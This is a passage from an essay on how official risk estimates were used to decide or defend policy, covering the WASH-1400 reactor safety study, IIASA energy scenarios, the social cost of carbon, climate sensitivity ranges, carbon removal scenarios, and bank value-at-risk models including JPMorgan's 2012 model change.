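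These comparisons developed from a section that Ramey had added to the plan. The section was in the style of the engineer Chauncey Starr, who hoped to win public support for nuclear power by comparing it with other technologies. The comparisons also fit Clarke's account of how experts make an unknown danger acceptable by likening it to familiar ones.

The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because the team had no matching figures for the delayed effects of fires or dam failures. The summary disclosed this in a footnote, but it was a serious omission because radiation can also cause cancer decades later. The summary discussed those cancers separately and said the extra cases would be hard to detect against the normal rate. Even a very large number of deaths can be hard to detect this way. If 2 million people in a region would die of cancer anyway, a 1 percent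 increase means 20,000 more deaths, and doctors might never notice it.

The charts also compared the motor vehicle figure, which came from a count of 55,791 deaths in one year, with a reactor figure calculated for an event that had never happened. According to the summary, the reactor probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five either way.

Rasmussen's team added that it was not judging whether the risk was acceptable, which was for a broader part of society to decide. The NRC was less careful. Its chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work" and stressed that the risk was very low compared with other risks. Some NRC statements made substantiating use of the report, citing it as confirmation of the commission's conviction that plants which met its rules were safe.

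The study also faced a deadline. In 1972 the AEC's chairman had told Congress that it would provide a basis for recommendations on extending the Price-Anderson Act, and by the autumn of 1975 the extension was due. At a later briefing, Victor Gilinsky, a commissioner, said there was "no question" that the publication schedule had been tied to the legislation, though Joseph Hendrie, by then the chairman, wondered whether the link mattered (NRC, 1978). Shortly before publication, a few staff members had two weeks to check parts of the final report. They concluded that the team had applied its method correctly, but they never saw the executive summary.

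### What the regulator withdrew and what it kept

Critics attacked the study, among them the Union of Concerned Scientists in its book *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts to review it under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included earlier critics and defenders of the study.

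Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called WASH-1400 a "conscientious and honest effort" but could not tell whether its probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. Weak treatment of common-cause failure would make it too low, while ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency would make it too high. They were certain that WASH-1400 understated its uncertainty, but they couldn't say by how much.

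They did not object to using judgement where data were missing. They noted that betting odds on horse races match the results remarkably well over the long run, because the people who set them know the horses. No one had that kind of experience with meltdowns. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one, which ruled out only very high rates. Like NASA's 24 shuttle flights before Challenger, this record was too short to distinguish between the team's estimate of 1 in 17,000 and the old estimate of 1 in a million.

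Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary much more harshly. They wrote that it was "a poor description of the contents of the report" and that people had misused it in arguments about reactors. The main report contained the first systematic calculations of delayed cancers, genetic damage and contaminated land, but the summary played them down. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the report.

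They strongly supported the method, though, and thought the NRC should use it more. It had already found that the largest single contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one of the two types of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors that had it. The study had also shown that small leaks and human error were important, but the NRC had done little to change its research or its rules in response.

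In January 1979 the commission accepted these findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commission no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable. But it kept the fault trees and the component analysis where the data were good enough, and supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation.

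The NRC allowed its staff to use the study's estimates to compare one design or requirement with another, or to rank possible accidents by importance, but not as the main basis of any regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear power with other dangers had to show how wide the uncertainty was. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would get the Lewis report with it.

The two-pump example shows why. Suppose cooling fails if both pumps fail, which happens once in 10,000 demands, or if their shared power supply fails, which happens twice in 10,000. The supply accounts for two-thirds of the risk, so engineers should improve it first. If both kinds of failure turn out to be ten times as common, the total is wrong by a factor of ten, but the supply still accounts for two-thirds of it. Hendrie made the same general point at the 1978 briefing, saying that much of the error cancels out when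 comparing two accident sequences in the same reactor that rest on the same data.

Lewis had come to doubt that the estimates could even be used for comparisons. He had told the commission that if one estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, it was hard to see how anyone could rank it against another. This is a fair objection when the error affects only one side of the comparison. If the figure for the pumps might be 100 times too low and the figure for the power supply is accurate, nobody knows which to fix first. Del Bunch, who presented the staff's position, replied that Lewis's own group had praised the study for showing that small leaks were important, which the study could not have done if its numbers meant nothing. The commissioners never fully settled the argument, and the instructions were a compromise that allowed comparisons but required staff to take the criticisms into account.

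The briefing also indicates how much the headline figure had mattered to licensing. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC's case for reactor safety depended on the study, so the NRC had to formally reconsider that case once the study was discredited. The staff replied that they had used the study only as a supplement in licensing decisions. If they were right, the commission could disown its best-known number without reopening any licences. The commission had mainly used the number in public, to defend reactors it was already licensing.

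### Three Mile Island

Newspapers reported that the NRC had revoked its support for the study. Murley, who later ran the agency's reactor regulation office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", as Wellock recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a post on the NRC's blog. The effect lasted about two months.

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped working. Backup pumps should have taken over, but a maintenance error had disabled them. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A misleading indicator in the control room led the operators to think the valve was closed, so they didn't realise the reactor was losing its cooling water, and they shut off pumps it needed. Part of the core melted. Very little radioactivity reached the public.

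The accident combined a small leak with human error. WASH-1400 had identified both as major sources of risk at a time when most safety work focused on large pipe breaks. But Bartel notes that Rasmussen's team had studied a different manufacturer's reactor and had not foreseen this sequence, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. The team had correctly expected that the containment would hold in such an accident.

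Three Mile Island is much weaker evidence for the study's overall probability. If 1 in 17,000 was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in the first 300 or so reactor-years was only about 2 percent. The accident may have been bad luck, but it suggests that meltdowns were more likely than the team had calculated. It restored the method's reputation because it confirmed the study's findings on the causes of accidents, which the commission had kept two months earlier.

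Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing reviews, new requirements, new designs and decisions about what to inspect. Wellock thinks risk assessment became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

The nuclear industry still sought that kind of proof. It launched a large research programme in 1981 and announced by 1984 that severe accidents were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had suggested. According to Bartel, the industry was trying to prevent new rules on severe accidents, so this was again a substantiating use, though with better methods.

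Regulators were slow to act on what they had learned. WASH-1400 had singled out the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using risk assessment in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its traditional reliance on several layers of protection. A 1998 guide explained how a plant's owner could use calculated changes in risk to support a request to alter the plant's licence.

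That made absolute numbers important again, and they could still be badly wrong. In 2001 the NRC wanted several plants to check for cracks where control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cited its risk assessment to argue for a delay. The NRC agreed after judging that the added probability of core damage was about 1 in 200,000, which was within its guidelines. When workers inspected the vessel in 2002, they found that leaking water had corroded a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel, down to a thin inner liner. The NRC later calculated that the probability of core damage while the hole existed had been about 6 in 1,000. The owner wanted the delay anyway and used the first estimate as a justification, but the estimate was probably an input to the NRC's decision, since a higher one would have exceeded the limit in its guidelines.

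### The argument after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down and their emergency power came on. Then a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted.

The sociologist John Downer thinks the Fukushima disaster should have damaged the reputation of reactor risk assessment more than it did. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), he cites a substantial body of social research suggesting that such calculations are "fundamentally unworkable", and asks why people went on trusting them. In *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), he answers that supporters of nuclear power explained the accident in ways that kept it from counting against other plants. Some stressed the unusual circumstances or how the plant had been run. Others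 said that its reactors were an old design, unlike most in service, or that engineers could correct the flaw.

Some of these explanations may well be true. A low sea wall at one plant has little bearing on the risk at a plant far from the sea. But an estimate of the total risk from nuclear power has to include the chance that somebody built a wall too low, that a regulator failed to notice, or that the analysts left something out. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a million a year, and there is a 1 percent chance the analysis missed a hazard that would cause an accident once in 1,000 years. The real risk is then about 11 in a million a year, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. The AEC's reviewers recognized this problem in 1974, when they wrote that a result of this kind was "only as good as human imagination has permitted".

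Airliners face the same problem in principle, but Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts can know how reliable airliners are in a way that they cannot with reactors. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year in aircraft whose designs change slowly, so a mistaken estimate soon shows up in the accident record. The world has only a few hundred power reactors, and they differ a good deal.

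The best-known defence comes from Robert Budnitz, a physicist who served on the Lewis review and later directed the NRC's research. Forty years on, he called WASH-1400 "a tour de force" and said that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He has some independent support. A German study using similar techniques got similar results, and in 1990 the NRC reassessed five American plants with 15 more years of data and found them somewhat safer than WASH-1400 had suggested. But studies that share a method can miss the same things. WASH-1400 covered only accidents that began inside a plant running at full power, so Budnitz's claim can't extend to floods and earthquakes. In 1978 the Lewis group, including Budnitz, was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed.

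Wellock's defence is more modest and easier to accept. The AEC conceived the study as public relations, and it failed at that, since the AEC was abolished and public support for nuclear power kept falling. But engineers learned new things about reactors from it. This is compatible with most of what Downer says, because Downer mainly disputes the claim that experts can calculate the probability of a catastrophe objectively and accurately, and an engineer who rejects that claim can still use a fault tree to find a bad valve.

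They differ more over what governments should do with the totals. Wellock thinks the method's greatest legacy is that it made the risk of accidents knowable. Downer and M. V. Ramana, in *Empires built on sand*, call reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible and argue that this has implications for how governments regulate nuclear power. Downer has the stronger case on the totals, at least for accidents too rare for the operating record to test. The Lewis group came close to this view in 1978. One of its members, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established.

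Downer doesn't attribute the survival of these estimates mainly to lying, and argues in another paper on Fukushima that examining the real ambiguities in complex technical claims is often more fruitful than alleging deception. The history of WASH-1400 mostly supports this view. Ramey openly wanted a reassuring answer, but Rasmussen's team published a meltdown probability far higher than it had led the AEC to expect. Even the team's critics on the Lewis review thought it had been honest.

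## What have climate and energy forecasts been used for?

Governments have used long-range climate and energy forecasts both to make decisions and to defend decisions they had already made. These forecasts look 50 or 100 years ahead, so nobody can check them before governments have to plan power stations and set climate targets. For example, a group of scientists near Vienna estimated how many reactors the world would need while Rasmussen's smaller team was estimating how often reactors would melt down.

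### Breeder reactors at IIASA

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. After the 1973 oil shock, it began a study of world energy that lasted more than seven years, involved over 140 scientists and cost at least $6.5 million. The main report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), set out two scenarios to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. In both, nuclear power supplied about 23 percent of the world's energy by 2030, much of it from fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use.

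Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to work on the study's three computer models and ended up investigating how much they added to the assumptions people had fed into them. One model estimated demand for energy, another found the cheapest way to supply it, and the third worked out the economic effects. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) also calculated that the nuclear forecast would require finishing a large plant every four to six days for 50 years.

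The test needed only a pocket calculator. For oil in Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, the inputs included the amount in the ground at each price and ceilings on yearly extraction and imports. Keepin assumed that the region would use its cheapest oil first and would always extract and import as much as the ceilings allowed. For electricity, Keepin took the projected demand as given and met it with the cheapest source up to that source's limit, then the next cheapest. The results fell almost exactly on the models' published curves. In the low-growth scenario, the electricity results matched for 35 years. The projected rise of the breeder reactor therefore came mostly from a growth limit that someone had entered as an input.

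The modellers had assumed that a year's supply of one kilowatt would cost $136 from a conventional reactor, $143 from a breeder and a little over $150 from coal. They also assumed that the price of uranium would jump, in 2005 for Western Europe and Japan, raising the cost of conventional nuclear power to $146. That made the breeder $3, or about 2 percent, cheaper, and from then on the cheapest plan was to build breeders as fast as the limits allowed. In the low-growth scenario for North America, Keepin raised nuclear costs by 16 percent and the limit on coal mining by 7 percent. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77 percent to zero, while coal's share rose from 8 percent to 85 percent.

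Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984) that the models were never meant to forecast anything. They wrote that the models were meant to keep a huge number of assumptions consistent, and that experts had taken great care over the limits Keepin copied. They also found a flaw in the North American test. Keepin's 7 percent increase in coal was a total over 50 years, and by 2030 it allowed almost 40 percent more coal than the original limit. When they reran the model with 16 percent higher nuclear costs and a 7 percent higher coal limit, nuclear power remained in the results.

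In a rerun of the IIASA energy scenario, a modest change in costs cut projected nuclear output in 2030 from 491 gigawatts to 160, and breeder output from 301 to 37. Häfele had been calling the study's conclusions "robust". By 1982, the real cost of both nuclear and coal power had already more than doubled. Keepin overstated the result, but the criticism holds. The journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), concluded that the study rested on opinions.

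In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), the sociologist Brian Wynne examines how the institute presented the study. He describes a campaign of articles, briefings and "speech upon speech" by Häfele, who treated the size of the team as proof of neutrality. With so many scientists, Häfele said, "it is impossible for us to hold an extreme one-sided view". This is legitimising use in Boswell's sense. When Keepin showed how little the models did, colleagues answered that everyone in the field already knew this and that the models were a minor part of the work. Wynne found that the study's own documents and other experts' reactions contradicted this answer.

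The study's leader, Häfele, already favoured breeders. The year the study began, he published *The Fast Breeder as a Cornerstone for Future Large Supplies of Energy* (Häfele, 1973). He said the scenarios went on to shape discussions in several governments, but it is hard to name a reactor built because of them, and the world has built only a handful of breeders since. An earlier forecast is more clearly linked to spending. Keepin recounts that a 1966 German study found breeders cheaper than conventional reactors, and that supporters used it to justify spending 96 million marks on two prototypes. The analysts were later found to have tuned some of the inputs to favour the breeder.

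### The price of a tonne of carbon

The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so the figure determines how much credit a rule gets for reducing emissions. A rule that avoids 10 million tonnes is credited with $510 million in benefits at $51 a tonne and $10 million at $1 a tonne.

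The government began using such figures partly because it lost a court case. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards for light trucks because officials had given avoided emissions no value, arguing that the right value was too uncertain. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2010 the Obama administration adopted a central figure of $21 per metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year, and it later raised its estimates as the models changed.

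| Administration | Dollars per tonne emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | 42 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Trump, from 2017 | about 1 to 7 | 7% and 3% | United States |
| Biden, 2021 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Biden, 2023 | 190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Trump, 2025 | none | none | none |

The $51 is the $42 estimate adjusted for inflation. Most of the other differences come from two choices. One is the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future harm. At 3 percent, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $52 today. At 2 percent it counts as $138, and at 7 percent as little more than $1. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the estimate depends heavily on the rate.

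The other choice is whose damage to count. At a 3 percent rate, leaving out harm to other countries reduced the estimate from about $50 to about $7. Raising the rate to 7 percent then reduced it to about $1. Officials could defend these choices by citing the budget office's 2003 instructions for agencies, which, according to the National Law Review, were to use both rates and consider domestic effects. Supporters of the worldwide figure answer that a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and that every country would emit too much if each counted only its own losses.

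Research also changed the estimate. In the Biden administration's 2023 revision, new models of climate and damage raised it from $76 to $120 at a fixed discount rate of 2.5 percent. The rest of the increase came from lowering the discount rate.

It is harder to show that the social cost of carbon changed what governments did. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) examined major federal rules since 2008 and found little evidence that it had affected policy. Including it rarely changed whether a rule looked better than doing nothing, since many of the rules saved enough fuel, or prevented enough ordinary air pollution, to pass a cost-benefit test without it. Donald Trump's order of March 2017 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review Obama's power plant rules and disbanded the group that produced the estimates. His administration's low estimates came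 after that order. The estimate rose to its highest level under Joe Biden, but *What economists just don't get about climate change* (Kaufman, 2026) points out that Biden's main climate law sidelined the carbon pricing that economists had long recommended.

In 2025 the second Trump administration abandoned the social cost of carbon. An executive order said that the calculation suffered from "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization". On 5 May, the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) revoked the $190 value and told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless a law plainly required it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). The budget office expected such cases to be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use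 of carbon cost* (2025). Friedman reported in the New York Times that Jeffrey Clark, who wrote the memo, cited too many "uncertainties", including whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. The court had rejected much the same argument in 2007.

Each side accused the other of putting politics first. EPA head Lee Zeldin said in an agency announcement that the Biden administration had used the measurement "to advance their climate agenda", accusing the administration of substantiating use. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the original federal estimate, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

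Leaving a cost out of a calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal limits on carbon from power plants. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) found that the agency's analysis put no price on the climate damage. On 12 February 2026 the administration revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) explains that the finding had required the government to regulate those gases.

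The EPA's draft repeal of the endangerment finding disputed the underlying science, but the agency dropped that argument and justified the repeal on legal grounds alone, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. Trump said the repeal, which also ended vehicle emissions standards, would save $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) reports that the government's own analyses put the costs at anywhere from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion. The administration went ahead even though the costs it published might exceed the savings, so neither estimate seems to have had much to do with the decision.

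The federal retreat does not bind the states. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026) reports that Virginia's governor published an energy plan in October 2026 that includes language on the social cost of carbon.

### A range that barely moved

*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Two groups of modellers had given the panel results of around 2 and around 4 degrees, and the panel allowed roughly half a degree for error on each side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, repeated the range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. By 1990 results from the available models ran from 1.9 to 5.2 degrees, but the IPCC saw no compelling reason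 to change the range.

In a 1998 article, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven, Shackley and Wynne argued that the range for climate sensitivity could stay the same because scientists kept changing what it meant. It could stand for the spread of model results or for the experts' own sense of what was plausible, and for years nobody attached a probability to it. The best guess also moved, from 3 degrees in 1979 to 2.5 in 1990. The vagueness helped researchers who built simple climate models, who could take the range as an input, and negotiators, who could treat it as settled while scientists went on arguing about clouds. A range that moved with every report would also have given opponents of climate policy an easy argument. In *Boundary Objects*, Lahn cites climate sensitivity as a stable example of a boundary object, something that different groups can share while each uses it in its own way.

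The article's explanation is plausible, but a stable range is weak evidence that the range was kept for convenience. Climate sensitivity is hard to measure, mainly because nobody knew how clouds would respond to warming, and the range could have stayed wide for that reason. The IPCC was also willing to change the numbers. In 2007 it raised the lower end to 2 degrees and gave a best estimate of 3. In 2013 it returned the lower end to 1.5 and, as the blog Making Science Public (2013) noted at the time, offered no best estimate because different kinds of evidence disagreed.

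In 2021 the IPCC finally narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees with a best estimate of 3, by combining evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, from warming since the nineteenth century, and from ancient climates. These three kinds of evidence are much stronger together if they are independent. For example, if each made a sensitivity of 1.5 degrees a third as likely as one of 3 degrees, together they would make it 1/27 as likely (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). The IPCC relied less than before on the sensitivities of climate models, some of which simulated implausibly fast warming.

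The new range for climate sensitivity lies entirely inside the one from 1979, so the old range had not misled anyone about the likely warming. Governments had already chosen their temperature targets by 2021, and the narrower range did not lead them to change those targets. The range had more influence on other calculations, such as the social cost of carbon. American officials used the IPCC's 2007 figures for climate sensitivity when they first set this cost, so a higher range would have raised the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide.

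Presenting a single agreed range also had a drawback. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) later argued that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, gave too little attention to scientific and political disagreement. In their view, this helped to politicise climate science and hindered a full political debate in the Netherlands.

### Carbon removal in the scenarios

Modellers who study how to meet a temperature target usually look for the cheapest way to do it. From the late 2000s, their scenarios increasingly included removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The most common method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and bury it. In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of the 116 scenarios likely to keep warming below 2 degrees relied on removal.

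Discounting helps explain why climate models' cheapest plans include carbon removal late in the century. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 60 years will cost $200, that is worth about $11 today at a discount rate of 5 percent. The cheapest plan will therefore include that removal ahead of any present-day cut that costs more than $11 a tonne. If emissions then rise for another decade, a modeller can add more removal at the end of the century, and the climate target still looks attainable.

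Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), called reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal fails, the people who face the extra warming will not be the ones who put off cutting emissions. The political scientist Oliver Geden similarly complained that scientific advisers had helped politicians believe there was always still time to act.

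Modellers reply that a scenario describes what would have to happen for the world to meet a target, and that governments asked for the targets. In 2015 the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to report on ways of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. The modellers also published the amounts of carbon removal in their scenarios, and critics relied on those figures. They had also tested scenarios without carbon capture. In the IPCC's 2014 report, ruling it out more than doubled the typical cost of meeting the strictest targets, and many models produced no solution at all. Politicians could have read that result as a warning about those targets.

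The modellers also responded to the criticism. In 2018 a team led by Arnulf Grubler at IIASA published a scenario that met the 1.5-degree target without burning plants and burying the carbon. It assumed that the world would use about 40 percent less energy in 2050 than it did then. That is also a bold assumption, but readers can see it immediately.

Small island states had campaigned for the 1.5-degree goal for years, and modellers had published very few scenarios that met it when the Paris conference accepted it, so the scenarios can't explain why governments adopted it. Nobody knows whether governments would have abandoned the older 2-degree target if the models had shown it to be out of reach. Many of the scenarios required removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by mid-century, and anyone using them as a plan would have started building removal plants. In the early 2020s,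 methods other than planting trees and managing land removed a little over a million tonnes a year. Governments accepted the conclusion that the target was attainable but mostly ignored the removal it depended on. The charge of using the scenarios as justification is therefore stronger against governments than against the modellers.

### Rules and targets that did change

In 2016 New York used the social cost of carbon to calculate a subsidy for three nuclear plants that were losing money. Regulators took the federal figure, about $43 per US ton for the years in question, and subtracted about $10 for the carbon price that a regional market already charged. They multiplied the rest by the roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide that each megawatt-hour of nuclear power avoided, which gave a subsidy of $17.48 per megawatt-hour. The state's governor already wanted to keep the plants open, so the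 estimate also served to defend the subsidy, but the amount did depend on it. The same formula would have given no subsidy with the first Trump administration's figure of $7.

Britain's climate target is a stronger case, because the same advisers looked at the question twice. British law required a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. After the Paris conference, the government's advisers, the Climate Change Committee, recommended in 2016 against tightening the target for the time being. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require cutting the world's net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. The government asked the committee to look again, and in May 2019 the committee recommended cutting Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. It estimated that this would cost no more than Parliament had accepted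 for the 80 percent target in 2008, because clean technology had become much cheaper. Parliament changed the law the following month. School strikes and street protests had made the change easier, and a prime minister about to leave office wanted a legacy, but the committee had changed its advice after the estimates changed.

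## What did risk models do for banks and their regulators?

Every evening, large banks estimate how much they might lose on their trades by the following evening. They can check these estimates the next day, whereas a forecast of the world's energy supply cannot be checked for decades. In the 1990s, regulators used such checks in a rule that penalized banks for estimates that turned out too low. The rule worked less well when a bank replaced its model, and it did not cover the estimates behind the largest losses of the 2008 financial crisis.

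### Value at risk

*Value at risk* is the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $20 million at the 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than $20 million on one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't show how much more, so it could be the same for a bank that loses $25 million on its worst days and one that loses $2 billion.

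Regulators make banks hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. In April 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial countries, proposed rules for how much capital banks should hold against trading losses. Banks complained that the rules were inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*, and the committee offered to let them calculate the amount with their own risk models instead. It adopted this option in January 1996, to take effect by the end of 1997.

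The banks had a reasonable case, since their models could account for trades that offset one another. But capital is expensive, so every bank now had a reason to prefer a low estimate. To counter this, the committee set the capital requirement at three times the model's estimate of ten-day value at risk and made banks check their models against their actual results.

### The back-test

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) defines an exception as a trading day on which a bank's loss exceeds its model's one-day figure. If a 99 percent model is correct, about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year should be exceptions. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, and the total determines what the regulator does.

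| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | None |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | Raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Raises the multiplier automatically, investigates, and requires the bank to improve the model |

A bank with a ten-day value at risk of $60 million would need $180 million of capital in the green zone and $240 million in the red zone.

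The yellow zone exists because no single cut-off separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. An accurate model has a 10.8 percent chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year by chance alone. A model that covers only 98 percent of days, so that losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should, still has a 44 percent chance of being placed in the green zone. At ten exceptions the regulator can be much more confident that the model is inaccurate, because an accurate one would produce that many in only about 1 year in 3,000.

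These probabilities hold only if one day's exception doesn't make another more likely, but in a crisis it often does. The committee recognised that a sudden change in the markets could give even a good model ten exceptions in a short time, but it wanted regulators to accept this excuse only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

A bank has 250 daily results a year against which to check its estimate of a loss that should happen once in 100 days, so a badly wrong estimate soon shows up. The records of shuttle flights and reactors are too short for that. Daily results can't be used to check estimates of much rarer losses, and VoxEU's *What are risk models good for?* argues that statistical models provide little or no information about those losses.

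In August 2007, the chief financial officer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation events" several days in a row. The economist John Kay points out that someone who checked a portfolio daily for a million years would have less than a one in a million chance of seeing one. Kay concludes that no such event had happened and that Goldman's models did not describe the world it operated in.

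### JPMorgan changes its model

A US Senate subcommittee documented what JPMorgan Chase did when its value at risk was too high. In early 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, was building a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. Other traders called the man who placed the trades the "London Whale". The position lost at least $6.2 billion.

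In mid-January the office's trades pushed the whole bank's value at risk above its internal limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the limit to $140 million rather than have the office reduce its position. The office was meanwhile finishing a new model, and senior executives received an email predicting that the model would cut the office's value at risk by 44 percent. When the bank adopted the model at the end of January, the office's figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The traders then increased the position.

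Staff at the bank had begun work on the new model in 2011 because they believed the old one overstated the risk. But according to the bank's later inquiry, the reviewers were under pressure to hurry, and they approved the model after very little back-testing. Staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. On 10 May JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

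Because of the limit, the estimate affected what the traders could do, so they had much to gain from changing it. The office also seems to have treated high and low numbers differently. Within weeks of the change, a separate risk measure showed that the position could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to what it did lose. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". It was reasonable to suspect an error, since the figure was two or three times higher than earlier ones. But the change to the estimate had halved it, which was just as large a shift, and the office had wanted to put the new figure into use quickly.

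The regulators' back-test might not have caught the problem. If the old figure was right and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed half that figure on about one day in eight, or nine times in the 15 weeks that the bank used the new model. That is enough for the yellow zone but not the red. The official test also covered the bank's trading as a whole, so gains elsewhere could offset one office's losses. The Senate investigators found that the traders had understated their losses, which would have hidden some exceptions too.

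### The Gaussian copula

Credit ratings of bundled loans had no equivalent of the back-test. To make a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the pool, called *tranches*. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. Investors in the top tranche lose money only if a large share of the borrowers default, so their risk depends mainly on how likely borrowers are to default together.

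The usual way to estimate this was a family of models called the *Gaussian copula*. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces it to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who developed the first version between 1987 and 1991. A simple version adds two random numbers for each borrower, both drawn from bell curves. One number is the same for all borrowers and can represent the state of the economy, while the other is specific to the borrower. A borrower defaults if the sum falls below a cut-off. The *correlation* sets how much weight the shared number gets. At 0, defaults are independent, and at 1, either all borrowers default or none do.

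Vasicek's formula for a very large pool shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose each borrower has a 2 percent chance of defaulting, and a tranche loses money only if more than 20 percent of borrowers default. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 28,000. At 0.3 it is about 1 in 150, and at 0.6 about 1 in 40. The average number of defaults is the same in all three cases. Correlated defaults pose the same problem as common-cause failure in reactor pumps.

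In the late 1990s David Li, who had trained as an actuary, extended the model to cover when each borrower would default. He borrowed the mathematics from work on "broken heart" syndrome, the tendency of people to die sooner after losing a spouse. Actuaries had found that allowing for it reduced the value of a couple's joint pension by about 5 percent.

Analysts had far less data on defaults than actuaries had on deaths. In 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's set the correlation between similar mortgage-backed securities at 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. The agency chose these correlations largely by judgement.

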